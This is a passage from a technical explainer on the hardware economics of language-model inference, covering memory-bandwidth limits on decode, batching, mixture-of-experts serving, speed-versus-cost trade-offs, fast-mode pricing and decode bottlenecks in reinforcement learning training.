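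Chips also don't overlap reading and arithmetic perfectly. How To Scale Your Model assumes that a chip reads the caches and works through the weights separately, so it adds the two durations. This gives about 7,200 tokens per second instead of 7,400 in the example with 1,000-token contexts. Precision makes a bigger difference. If the chip stores weights at 8 bits but converts them to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, its peak speed is halved, and arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at about 103 requests instead of 206.

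Chips do not always reach even the bandwidth on their datasheets. Nvidia's B200 consists of two processor dies, each with half of the memory beside it. If software puts a request's cache in the memory beside one die and only that die reads it, Singh calculates, the cache arrives at 4 TB/s instead of 8. On AMD's MI300X, which has eight compute dies, the same mistake could reduce bandwidth by a factor of eight. Singh derived these figures from specifications, not measurements. Software can avoid most of the loss by spreading each cache over the whole package.

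Using a single chip is the least realistic part of the example, because the weights take up half its memory. Companies usually spread a model of this size over several chips. Eight H200s can share one copy of the weights, which leaves 1,058 GB for caches, enough for 100 requests of 32,000 tokens. Each chip then contributes about 430 tokens per second, twice as many as before. The chips also have to exchange partial results. Epoch AI reports that this takes 30 microseconds with one protocol on an H100 machine. At that speed, two exchanges per layer would add about 5 milliseconds to a 29-millisecond step.

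Short requests gain almost as much from the extra room for caches. At 1,000 tokens of context, each of the eight chips generates about 13,700 tokens per second, so a token at 32,000 tokens of context still takes 32 times as much chip time as one at 1,000. The penalty for length therefore does not come from using a single chip.

### Why a long chain costs more per token

When caches fill the server's memory, requests with twice the context each take up twice the space, so half as many fit at once and each token uses about twice as much of the chip's time. On the single H200, generating a million tokens takes a little over two minutes at a context of 1,000 tokens and about 77 minutes at 32,000.

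A reasoning chain passes through all these lengths as it grows. Suppose many users start chains at different times, so the server always holds some that have just started and some that are nearly finished, and the prompts are short enough to ignore. For chains of 8,000 tokens, the average context is 4,000 tokens, 54 requests fit, and each chain uses 4.3 seconds of the chip's time. For chains of 32,000 tokens, the average context is 16,000 tokens, only 13 requests fit, and each chain uses 71 seconds. The longer chain has four times as many tokens but uses about 16 times as much chip time, because chip time grows with the square of the length. Four attempts of 8,000 tokens each would need only about 17 seconds.

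A long prompt weakens this effect, because the cache is already large when decode begins. After a prompt of 20,000 tokens, generating 32,000 tokens takes six times as much chip time as generating 8,000. If the server handles only one request at a time, chip time grows almost in proportion to output length, since the chip spends nearly all its time reading the weights. But this hardly saves anything, because a chain of 32,000 tokens then occupies the chip for more than eight minutes.

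Chip time can therefore grow faster than the number of output tokens. If a company improves a model's capability by making its chains of thought four times as long, it may need four to sixteen times as much chip time, depending on the prompts, the batch sizes and the size of the model's cache. Counting arithmetic operations also understates the increase. In the example with short prompts, the longer chain takes only about 4.8 times as many operations as the shorter one, even with attention included.

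### Short contexts in large batches

In the H200 table, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory only in the first row. Each additional request adds 0.071 milliseconds of arithmetic, plus the time to read its cache. At a context of about 1,040 tokens, the two are equal. Beyond that length, each request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so reading takes longer no matter how many requests the server adds.

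When contexts are short enough, batching more requests together can make arithmetic the limit instead of memory bandwidth, if the memory has room for them. With contexts of 250 tokens, this happens at about 272 requests, and throughput levels off at 14,100 tokens per second. Examples of such work include sorting short messages into categories and translating single sentences in bulk. At that point a higher peak FLOP/s would raise throughput, but more bandwidth would not.

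In a similar calculation for the H100, Singh puts the limit at about 1,400 tokens and concludes that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters". This is close to right for a reasoning model with a design like Llama's, which passes 1,400 tokens early in its chain of thought, but it is too strong as a general claim because the limit depends on how much cache the model stores per token. A model with the same number of weights that stored a fifth as much per token could still be limited by arithmetic on the H200 at contexts of up to 5,000 tokens.

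Memory can still limit decode when the batch is large. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with 30 billion weights on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context and 256 requests. The batch is large enough for arithmetic to limit the multiplications by the weights, but these take only about 5 of the 21 milliseconds in a step, and the chips spend the other 16 reading caches.

### Long prompts and short replies

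Some tasks require a model to read much more than it writes. Finding one clause in a contract may involve processing 30,000 tokens of input and writing 50. The online explainer *Inference Arithmetic* compares prefill and decode for a model with 69 billion weights, using figures that match a pair of H100s. Prefill of 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds and is limited entirely by arithmetic, while one decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds. The chips could process about 350 prompt tokens in the time they need to write one more token for each user.

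For an agent, the balance between arithmetic and memory depends on whether the server has kept the cache. Suppose an agent has 30,000 tokens of conversation and writes a 300-token command, again using Llama 3.1 70B on the H200. Without a stored cache, prefill takes roughly 3 seconds of arithmetic. Writing the command takes 1.2 seconds of the chip's time per request if seven such requests share the chip. Without the cache, this workload would benefit more from faster arithmetic than from faster memory.

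When 85 percent of the input is already in the cache, roughly the share OpenRouter reports for agents, prefill shrinks to about half a second and decode again takes up most of the time. Keeping old caches mainly saves arithmetic, so the remaining work depends more heavily on memory. Two companies running the same agent could therefore be limited by different parts of the chip, depending on how much of the input each has cached.

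### Mixtures of experts

For a single request, a mixture of experts largely escapes the limit, since each token uses only some of the weights. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token, according to Patel and Singh. With one-byte weights, an H200 could read those 12.9 billion in 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 9.7 milliseconds for the whole model.

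Different requests use different experts, however. In each layer, Mixtral sends each token to two of eight experts. If the choices were random, a batch of eight requests would use 90 percent of the experts on average, and a batch of 16 would use 99 percent. The chip then reads nearly the whole model in every step but still does the arithmetic for only 12.9 billion weights per token.

This makes it harder to keep the arithmetic units busy. On the H200, a dense model of any size with one-byte weights needs a batch of 206 requests before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Mixtral needs about 750. Once cache reads are included, no batch size is enough for Mixtral at contexts beyond about 480 tokens, less than half the limit for the dense Llama. A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic, which decode already has to spare, but it saves less reading as the batch grows. It can still be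 cheaper to serve, because it may do the same work as a dense model that has many more weights.

### One request on a fast chip

A robot, or an assistant that runs on a single machine, often handles only one request at a time. By the roofline calculation, this should be the clearest case of a memory limit, with the time per token equal to the bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, whose bandwidth ranges from 300 GB per second on the L4 to 3,350 GB per second on the H100. Chen measured the time per token at contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and compared it with the theoretical minimum.

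Running Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, the L4 took 63 milliseconds per token against a minimum of 51, so it reached 81 percent of its possible speed. The H100 took 17 milliseconds against a minimum of 4.6, or 27 percent of its possible speed. When Chen repeated the H100 run ten times in a later series, the average was 14.8 milliseconds, or about 31 percent. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

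Chen attributes the gap to the time it takes to start each operation. To produce one token, the computer's main processor launches close to 300 small programs, called kernels, on the GPU. Each launch takes roughly the same time on any GPU. On the L4, the kernels run long enough that the launch time hardly matters, but the H100 finishes each kernel quickly and then waits for the next.

Chen tested this explanation with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it without launching each one individually. Chen decided in advance that the explanation would fail if the H100 sped up by less than a factor of about 1.15, or the L4 by more than that. The H100 sped up by a factor of 1.26, from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, and the L4 by only 1.03.

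This is good evidence that kernel launches slow down decode on a fast GPU. It does not show that they account for most of the gap, although Chen calls them the binding constraint. CUDA Graphs saved 3 milliseconds, while the gap to the theoretical minimum was about 10. Even with CUDA Graphs on, the H100 reached less than 40 percent of its possible speed. Some of the remaining loss may come from kernels too short for the memory to reach full speed, but the experiment did not test this.

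Chen's software also seems to have been far from the best available, at least for long contexts. With four requests of 16,384 tokens each on the H100, the weights and caches come to about 19 GB, which should take under 6 milliseconds to read. Chen measured 55 milliseconds and a peak memory use of 79 GB, so the program was probably making large extra copies of its data. Systems built for serving many users already use CUDA Graphs, as Chen notes, and they run larger batches, which spread the launch overhead over more tokens. At a context of 2,048 tokens, going from one request to four on the H100 raised the time per step only from 11.8 to 14.8 milliseconds, so the chip produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second.

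The study does not cover large models or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so its percentages do not apply to the systems on which companies run their best models. Its more general finding probably does apply to them. It found that a chip can run well below its bandwidth limit while also being far from its arithmetic limit. A new chip with twice the bandwidth may therefore be less than twice as fast on a single chain of reasoning until software can use the extra bandwidth.

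Software can also keep smaller weights from speeding up decode as much as they should. On the L4, Chen compressed Qwen's weights from 16 bits to about 4, which should have cut the minimum time per token from 51 to 13 milliseconds. One common program still took 59 milliseconds and another took 45, while a third, with kernels written for that generation of GPU, took 17.

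## How fast can one chain of reasoning run, and what does speed cost?

At 50 tokens per second, a reasoning chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 100 seconds. High total throughput doesn't shorten this wait, because a system that produces 100,000 tokens per second for 2,000 users gives each of them only 50. Buying more such systems lets a company serve more people but doesn't make any single chain finish sooner.

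Fifty tokens per second is an ordinary speed. In Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, says servers commonly start a new step about every 20 milliseconds. As in the H200 example, a chip with a full memory reads all of it once per step, so dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time per step. For Nvidia's Rubin generation, Pope divides 288 GB by 20 TB/s and gets about 15 milliseconds. The ratio has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of HBM because capacity and bandwidth grew together.

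A company can run a chain of reasoning faster by putting fewer requests in each step or spreading the model over more chips, but both raise the cost of a token.

### Erdil's frontier of speed and cost

Erdil built a model to estimate how fast a language model can run at a given price. Its inputs are the dimensions of the language model, the context length and the properties of the GPU. For the H100, Erdil assumes a rent of $2 per hour, 70 percent of peak arithmetic speed and 75 percent of the advertised bandwidth. He also includes two fixed delays, 4 microseconds to launch a kernel and at least 6.8 microseconds each time the GPUs exchange results. The time for a step is the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time, plus the time for launches and exchanges. Multiplying this time by the rent of all the GPUs and dividing by the batch size gives the cost per token. The program tries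 many combinations of batch size and number of GPUs and keeps those that no other combination beats on both speed and cost.

In the simplest case, with one GPU and short contexts, the best batch size is the one at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Adding requests up to that point lowers the cost per token without slowing generation, and adding more after it only slows generation. Pope puts this balance at roughly 2,400 requests for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its weights per token. With many GPUs, each request also adds to the data they must exchange, so faster generation requires smaller batches. The table gives Erdil's results for three models with 8-bit weights, at short contexts and with a small helper model that guesses tokens ahead.

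| Model | Highest speed (tokens/s) | GPUs at highest speed | Efficient speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

The highest speeds are reached by serving one request at a time, regardless of cost. The efficient speeds are optimal in the model for customers who value speed highly. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if a token's value to the customer grew with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token arriving twice as fast was worth about eight times as much. The table uses a slightly steeper rule. Even at its highest speed, Llama 3.1 405B would need almost 14 minutes to generate 100,000 tokens, and longer in practice because the cache grows with each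 token.

### Why more chips stop helping

If chips could exchange data instantly, a company could make a model run as fast as it liked by adding GPUs. Each eightfold increase in GPUs would make the model four times as fast and double the cost per token. But real exchanges take time, and the chips must combine their partial results after each multiplication by a table of weights before starting the next. A standard layer has four such multiplications in a row, so the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B need 320 exchanges for every token.

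Erdil estimates that link bandwidth becomes the main constraint only for messages above about 10 MB, which would require batches of 500 or more requests per GPU. Below that size, the fixed delay of each exchange matters more, and it grows with the number of GPUs taking part.

In a simplified version of the model, W is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights, and D is the number of exchanges per token times the delay between two neighbouring GPUs, about 1 microsecond. With n GPUs,

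Time per token = W ÷ n + 2 × D × (√n − 1)

The equation has a square root because the best way to split each weight matrix is by both rows and columns, so that only about √n GPUs take part in any one exchange. These GPUs pass their results around a ring twice, which takes 2 × (√n − 1) hops. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s, W is 42 milliseconds and D is 0.32 milliseconds. The table shows the equation's results for different numbers of GPUs.

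| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanges | Time per token | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 6.3 ms | 159 |

The language model runs fastest on 26 GPUs. With four times as many, the GPUs finish reading from memory sooner but spend so long exchanging results that the model is about as slow as it was on eight. A large system would arrange its GPUs as a tree instead of a ring, which reduces the slowdown, but in Erdil's full model there is still a number of GPUs at which each language model runs fastest.

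### The cube root of bandwidth

Setting the derivative of the equation to zero gives the best number of GPUs, (W ÷ D)^(2/3). Putting that number back into the equation gives the shortest possible time per token. For large models it is approximately

Shortest time ≈ 3 × D^(2/3) × W^(1/3)

W is the size of the weights divided by the memory bandwidth, so the time per token falls only with the cube root of bandwidth. Model size affects the time through W, to the power of one third, and through D, because larger models have more layers. In a well-known family of dense models, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of model size. D is raised to the power of two thirds, so it contributes an exponent of one sixth. The two exponents add up to one half, so the time per token grows with the square root of model size.

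Measurements fit the square-root rule more closely than one would expect from such a crude model. At their fastest, Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaled up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil cautions that the rule leaves out several effects, which happen to cancel.

If speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, ten times the bandwidth makes a model only about 2.2 times as fast. There is less evidence for this. Groq's chips read their small on-chip memory at up to 80 TB/s, 24 times the H100's rate, which would make a model about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 Groq served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia hardware. That is roughly consistent with the cube root, but Groq's chips differ from Nvidia's in much more than bandwidth.

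The figure of 2.2 also assumes that the company uses the faster memory to move to a smaller group of GPUs, which spends less time on exchanges. In the Llama example, the best number of GPUs drops from 26 to about 6. The unsimplified equation then gives a gain of 2.6, because the approximation leaves out a term that matters for small groups. If the company keeps all 26 GPUs, the gain is only 1.5. The simplified model also leaves out the fixed delays for launching kernels and starting exchanges. Over 320 exchanges, these add about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would hold Llama 3 70B below 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory, unless software produces several tokens per pass. With these delays included, the gain from ten times the bandwidth is again about 1.5.

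This applies to a dense model with a short context, run by a company that wants the highest speed at any price. Bandwidth is worth more when contexts are long and cost matters. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, reads 36 GB of cache for each token at a context of 100,000 tokens. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens on rented H100s. Ten times the bandwidth at the same rent would cut that to 61 cents. For long reasoning chains, faster memory therefore lowers the cost per token almost in proportion to the added bandwidth, but raises the top speed much less.

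### How fast could better links make it?

Nvidia's researchers calculate much higher limits. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) present a performance model, LIMINAL, whose equation has the same form as Erdil's. The chip they model has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, and resembles Nvidia's Blackwell. They leave out software overhead and assume that an exchange among more than 16 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, regardless of the number of chips. In a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*, their co-author Sankaralingam gives limits for more models.

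| Model | One user on 8 chips (tokens/s) | One user on 128 chips (tokens/s) | Throughput of 128 full chips (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 780 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 | 114,000 |
| Kimi K2 | does not fit | 2,600 | 111,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 | 5,000 | 115,000 |

In the last column each user gets only 42 tokens per second, since a chip needs 24 milliseconds to read its 96 GB.

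For Llama 3 70B, LIMINAL's speed limit is about eleven times Erdil's. Most of the gap comes from the time chips spend exchanging results. In LIMINAL, they do this three times per layer, or 240 times per token, which takes 0.36 milliseconds in total, while 128 chips read the 70 GB of weights in 0.14 milliseconds. Erdil's fixed delays alone take ten times as long as LIMINAL's exchanges. Erdil took those delays from the code of Nvidia's communication library. Davies and colleagues took theirs from other kinds of chips with very fast links, so their limits describe what engineers might reach, while Erdil's are closer to what companies could buy in 2024. The revised *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 7.6 percent against existing hardware, which is good evidence for the equation but does not show that 128 GPUs will ever exchange results in 1.5 microseconds.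 Sankaralingam's chart of these delays marks "today" and "feasible" as separate points.

The limits for mixture-of-experts models are also less settled than they appear in the table. The first version of the paper gave DeepSeek-V3 about 660 tokens per second on 128 chips, just over a quarter of the later figure.

The benefit of faster memory also depends on this delay. Davies and colleagues expect four times the bandwidth to make Llama 3 405B about three times as fast, whereas it would be only 1.6 times as fast if speed grew with the cube root of bandwidth. But when they varied bandwidth alone, they assumed that exchanges between chips take 200 nanoseconds. Their equation implies that quadrupling bandwidth would make a single answer from Llama 3 70B on 128 chips about 2.3 times as fast with exchanges that short, but only about 1.3 times as fast with exchanges of 1.5 microseconds.

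Gaining the last few percent of speed sharply reduces the number of tokens a system produces per watt. At a context of 4,000 tokens, 128 chips could generate 2,059 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3 70B. If that user accepts 1,913, the chips can serve many others in the same steps, and the system produces nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Davies and colleagues see no way to reach 10,000 tokens per second or more through hardware alone. Those speeds would require smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to generate several tokens in parallel.

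### What companies charge for speed

Anthropic sells the same model at two speeds, which offers a rough check on these calculations. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the faster setting produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second without changing the model's abilities. When fast mode launched in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens in that mode, six times the normal $5 and $25 (Willison 2026, *Claude*). The Claude Code version of *Fast mode* listed the same fast prices in June.

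Pope attributes the surcharge mainly to batch size. If a company speeds up a model 2.5-fold on the same chips, each step takes 40 percent as long. If each token also costs six times as much, only a fifteenth as many requests share each step. The roofline model from the previous section allows this if, at normal speed, caches take up about 64 percent of the reading time and weights the other 36 percent, because the time spent reading weights doesn't shrink with the batch.

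But the same June price list had Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode at $10 and $50. Its standard price was still $5 and $25, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, so fast mode had gone from six times the standard price to twice, with the same advertised gain in speed. The roofline model can explain a doubled price just as easily, with a fifth as many requests per step and caches taking up 75 percent of the reading time. Nearly any surcharge would fit some plausible cache share, so the prices are a weak test of the theory. They do show that the hardware did not require the original factor of six. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the model quickly, for instance by guessing more tokens ahead, or it may have set the first price high because capacity was short.

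A doubled price is close to the theoretical minimum. Even with no delays between chips, 2.5 times the speed would cost about 1.6 times as much. Paying far more would not buy unlimited speed, because even a user with exclusive use of the chips must wait for them to read the weights and exchange results. A slow mode would save little, since each request needs its own arithmetic and cache reads however long it waits.

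Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks (*Fast mode*, Claude Code). Serial speed matters most when someone or something is waiting for the answer, such as a programmer or the next step of a research project.

### Splitting the chain

A company can avoid much of the problem if it can replace one long chain with several short ones. At 50 tokens per second per chain, ten chains of 10,000 tokens running in parallel finish in about 3 minutes, while a single chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 33. The short chains also use less total chip time, because their caches stay short, and they don't need faster memory or special links.

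Whether the ten short chains are as useful as the long one depends on the task. They work well when each has a fair chance of success on its own and something can pick out the right one, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. Without such a check, more attempts help less, as o1's majority votes showed. Parallel chains also suit jobs that split into separate pieces, such as searching a thousand documents or looking for the same mistake in every file of a program.

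Parallel chains are a poor substitute for one long chain when each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent tracking down a fault has to run the program and find where it fails before it can choose what to check next. Ten agents starting at the same time would mostly repeat the same first steps. A long proof whose second half uses a result from the first has the same problem. Parallel chains also help little when a task is too hard for a chain of 10,000 tokens to make any progress, because ten failed attempts can't be combined into a solution.

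Most large tasks probably mix sequential and parallel work. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 tokens have to come one after another and ten parallel chains can share the rest. At 50 tokens per second, the work takes about 12 minutes, slightly less than the 13 minutes a single chain would need in a fast mode at 2.5 times the speed. Using both parallel chains and the fast mode cuts the time to about 5 minutes. More parallel chains can't reduce the 10 minutes that the 30,000 sequential tokens take at normal speed, so the only way to shorten that part is to generate its tokens faster.

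## Does training a reasoning model also wait on decode?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the chips first have to generate those answers one token at a time. Pretraining doesn't need this step because the text already exists.

### One training cycle

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. In each cycle, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, for 768 rollouts in total. A program checked each final answer and scored it 1 or −1. The training software then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and sent the new weights to the chips that generated the next 768 rollouts.

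Many companies score each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. The score is the answer's distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the chips have generated all 16 answers.

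Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the cycle into four timed phases.

| Phase | Work for the hardware |
|---|---|
| Writing rollouts | A short prefill, then decode |
| Scoring | A checking program, or inference if another model acts as judge |
| Updating the weights | Ordinary training arithmetic, with all tokens of an answer in parallel |
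| Sending the new weights | Data transfer between chips |

By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generating the rollouts accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. It would also take about a quarter of the time if the chips were equally efficient in both phases.

### How long the rollouts take

In published measurements, rollouts take half to nine tenths of the cycle. The table covers synchronous systems, in which the update waits for every rollout to finish. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured training at ByteDance, *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) at Moonshot AI, and *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) on a cluster with Alibaba. The share for *TAILROLL* (2026) is its rollout time of 1,946 seconds divided by its total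 step time of 3,135 seconds.

| Source | Model | Longest answers (tokens) | Hardware | Rollout share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | 16,000 | not given | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | 16,000 | not given | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | up to 96,000 across tasks | 256 H800s | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | up to 96,000 across tasks | 256 H800s | 63% |
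| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 16,000 | 32 H800s | 66–72% |
| *TAILROLL* | Qwen3-14B | 16,000 | not given | 62% |

For Kimi-K2, rollouts took 87 percent of the time and the update took only 10 percent. If the same chips did three times as much arithmetic in the update as in the rollouts, they worked about 26 times as fast during the update. The same calculation for Qwen2-VL-72B gives a factor of about six.

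These papers all present systems for speeding up rollouts, so the researchers had a reason to pick workloads with slow rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took a smaller share of the time in their own runs, 49 percent with fairly short answers and 58 percent with longer chains of thought. But they averaged over only the first 60 steps, and answers often lengthen during training, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. In the ByteDance run, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, rollouts took over 95 percent of the time.

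If better memory halved the rollout time, a training cycle that spends 87 percent of its time on rollouts would finish 1.8 times as fast, and one that spends 49 percent would finish 1.3 times as fast. Halving the update time instead would speed up the first cycle by only 5 percent.

### Waiting for the longest answer

Some GPUs sit idle for part of the rollout. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 1,100 tokens takes 22 seconds and one of 16,000 takes more than five minutes. A synchronous system cannot update the weights until the last answer is complete. In the ByteDance run, the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase.

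Qin and colleagues observed two memory problems in a single rollout phase. Early on, the growing KV caches did not all fit, so the server dropped some and recomputed them later. Toward the end, only a few very long answers were still running, and this tail took up nearly half the phase. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming the Long-Tail* that decode depends especially heavily on memory in this tail because the batches are small. Assigning the idle chips to the remaining answers often helps little because it adds communication.

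Better scheduling recovers some of this time without changing the hardware. Gao and colleagues start 25 percent more problems than they need, with 25 percent more answers to each, and keep the ones that finish first. They run the slow problems in occasional separate rounds. Together with other improvements, this made training 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used open-source system, with nearly the same accuracy. Much of the rollout share in the table therefore comes from how the software schedules the work.

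### Learning from outdated weights

In asynchronous training, some chips generate answers continuously while others update the weights. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 Nvidia GB200 GPUs for generation, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used 16 of 24 GPUs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes starting a new rollout whenever one finishes, which keeps the batch full while longer rollouts continue.

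Generation can still take several times as much compute as training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, describes a run for its 32-billion-weight model with 20 machines generating and 8 training, in which the training machines still spent 75 percent of their time waiting for data. It reports that generation used about five times as much compute as training for this model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-weight model. The factor of 14 comes from dividing seven generating machines by two training machines that were busy a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives ten for the larger model, so the reported factor of five may be too low.

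The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from answers generated with older weights. Engineers measure this lag by the number of updates made since then. If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current ones give it 0.3, the software can multiply that token's effect by 1.5 to correct for the difference. When the old and current weights differ a lot, some of these factors become very large and make the update unreliable, so most methods cap them.

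A few updates of lag seem harmless. Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight updates worked equally well. Larger lags can hurt performance. In *GAC* (2026), a synchronously trained model with 8 billion weights scored 53.8 percent on a set of reasoning benchmarks. At a lag of 16, existing correction methods lost four to five points, while the paper's own method reached 53.7 percent. At a lag of 32, the standard algorithm without special correction collapsed. *COPC* (2026) reports that its method still outperforms other asynchronous methods at a lag of 64, while training runs 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous baseline.

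These results suggest that better algorithms can remove most of the penalty, but each result comes from the people who proposed the method. Gholipour and colleagues note that nobody has compared the methods at the same lag. Qin and colleagues say some teams still prefer synchronous training because it is easier to reproduce and its rewards are more stable.

A long rollout can also receive new weights partway through, which leaves it with a KV cache computed from the old weights. Khatri and colleagues keep using that cache, whereas the system in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) recomputes it after every update. Recomputing is prefill, so it adds arithmetic, and the amount grows with the length of the unfinished answers.

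### Do rollouts need throughput or speed?

No user is waiting for a rollout, so a company can accept low serial speed and batch as many requests as memory allows. Training therefore probably needs expensive fast decoding much less than a programmer at a keyboard does. But batching does not reduce cache reads, which take most of the time when answers are long. *SortedRL* (2026) likewise identifies HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on rollout throughput.

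Each chip's batch can also be small, because the rollouts are split across many chips. If Khatri and colleagues had only one set of 768 rollouts in progress on their 64 generating GPUs, each GPU would handle 12. Even nine sets at once would give each only 108. With 16-bit weights, a B200, the GPU in these systems, needs about 281 requests before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, even with no caches to read. Adding chips to finish each cycle sooner leaves fewer rollouts per chip. A company can compensate by using more problems per update, which in these experiments slowed early progress but led to a better final result.

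Serial decoding speed also limits training, though less directly. In a synchronous system, each cycle takes at least as long as its longest rollout. At 50 tokens per second, a thousand cycles with rollouts of 32,000 tokens take at least a week, regardless of the number of chips.

Asynchronous training removes this minimum, but slow rollouts then increase the lag. Suppose the weights change every two minutes. A rollout of 32,000 tokens takes almost 11 minutes, or about five updates. One of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, or about 17 updates, which is more than twice the limit that Khatri and colleagues chose. Adding chips makes the lag worse if the company uses the additional rollouts to update more often. It can instead use larger batches, generate faster, or choose a method that tolerates more lag. Faster decode reduces only the lag that builds up while a rollout is being written, which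 *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates from the lag that builds up while the rollout waits for the trainer.

Agents that use software add delays unrelated to decode. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports training episodes of more than 40 minutes on a desktop computer, including time for loading applications and entering content. The programs run on ordinary processors, so faster memory on the AI chip would not speed them up.

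### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They describe the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

Score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

C is the number of GPU-hours spent, M is the number needed for half of the possible gain, and s describes how steeply the score rises. For their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 100,000 well. The ceiling was 64.5 percent and s was 1.7. With that value of s, reaching 90 percent of the possible gain takes 3.6 times as many GPU-hours as reaching half of it, and reaching 99 percent takes 15 times as many.

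Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so getting the better final model requires more decode. Because the study counts GPU-hours, training on chips that generate faster would reach a given score in fewer hours. Faster chips would raise the ceiling only if the company used them for longer answers, larger batches or a larger model. The experiments mainly cover mathematics and two model sizes, so the numbers may not apply to training leading models.

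### How much laboratory compute is at stake?

Reinforcement learning was a small part of training in the first well-documented case. DeepSeek spent about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining. Even infinitely fast decode would have saved less than 4 percent of the total. Khatri and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Even after that growth, reinforcement learning can still use less compute than pretraining, and the figures do not include its current share.

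Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that released models' final training runs made up 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Generating synthetic data and running reinforcement learning experiments also use decode, but the estimates do not separate them from other work.

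Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak arithmetic rate in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning. Depending on which range is right, an operation in reinforcement learning takes roughly two to seven times as much chip time as one in pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of the hardware bill is therefore larger than its share of training FLOP.

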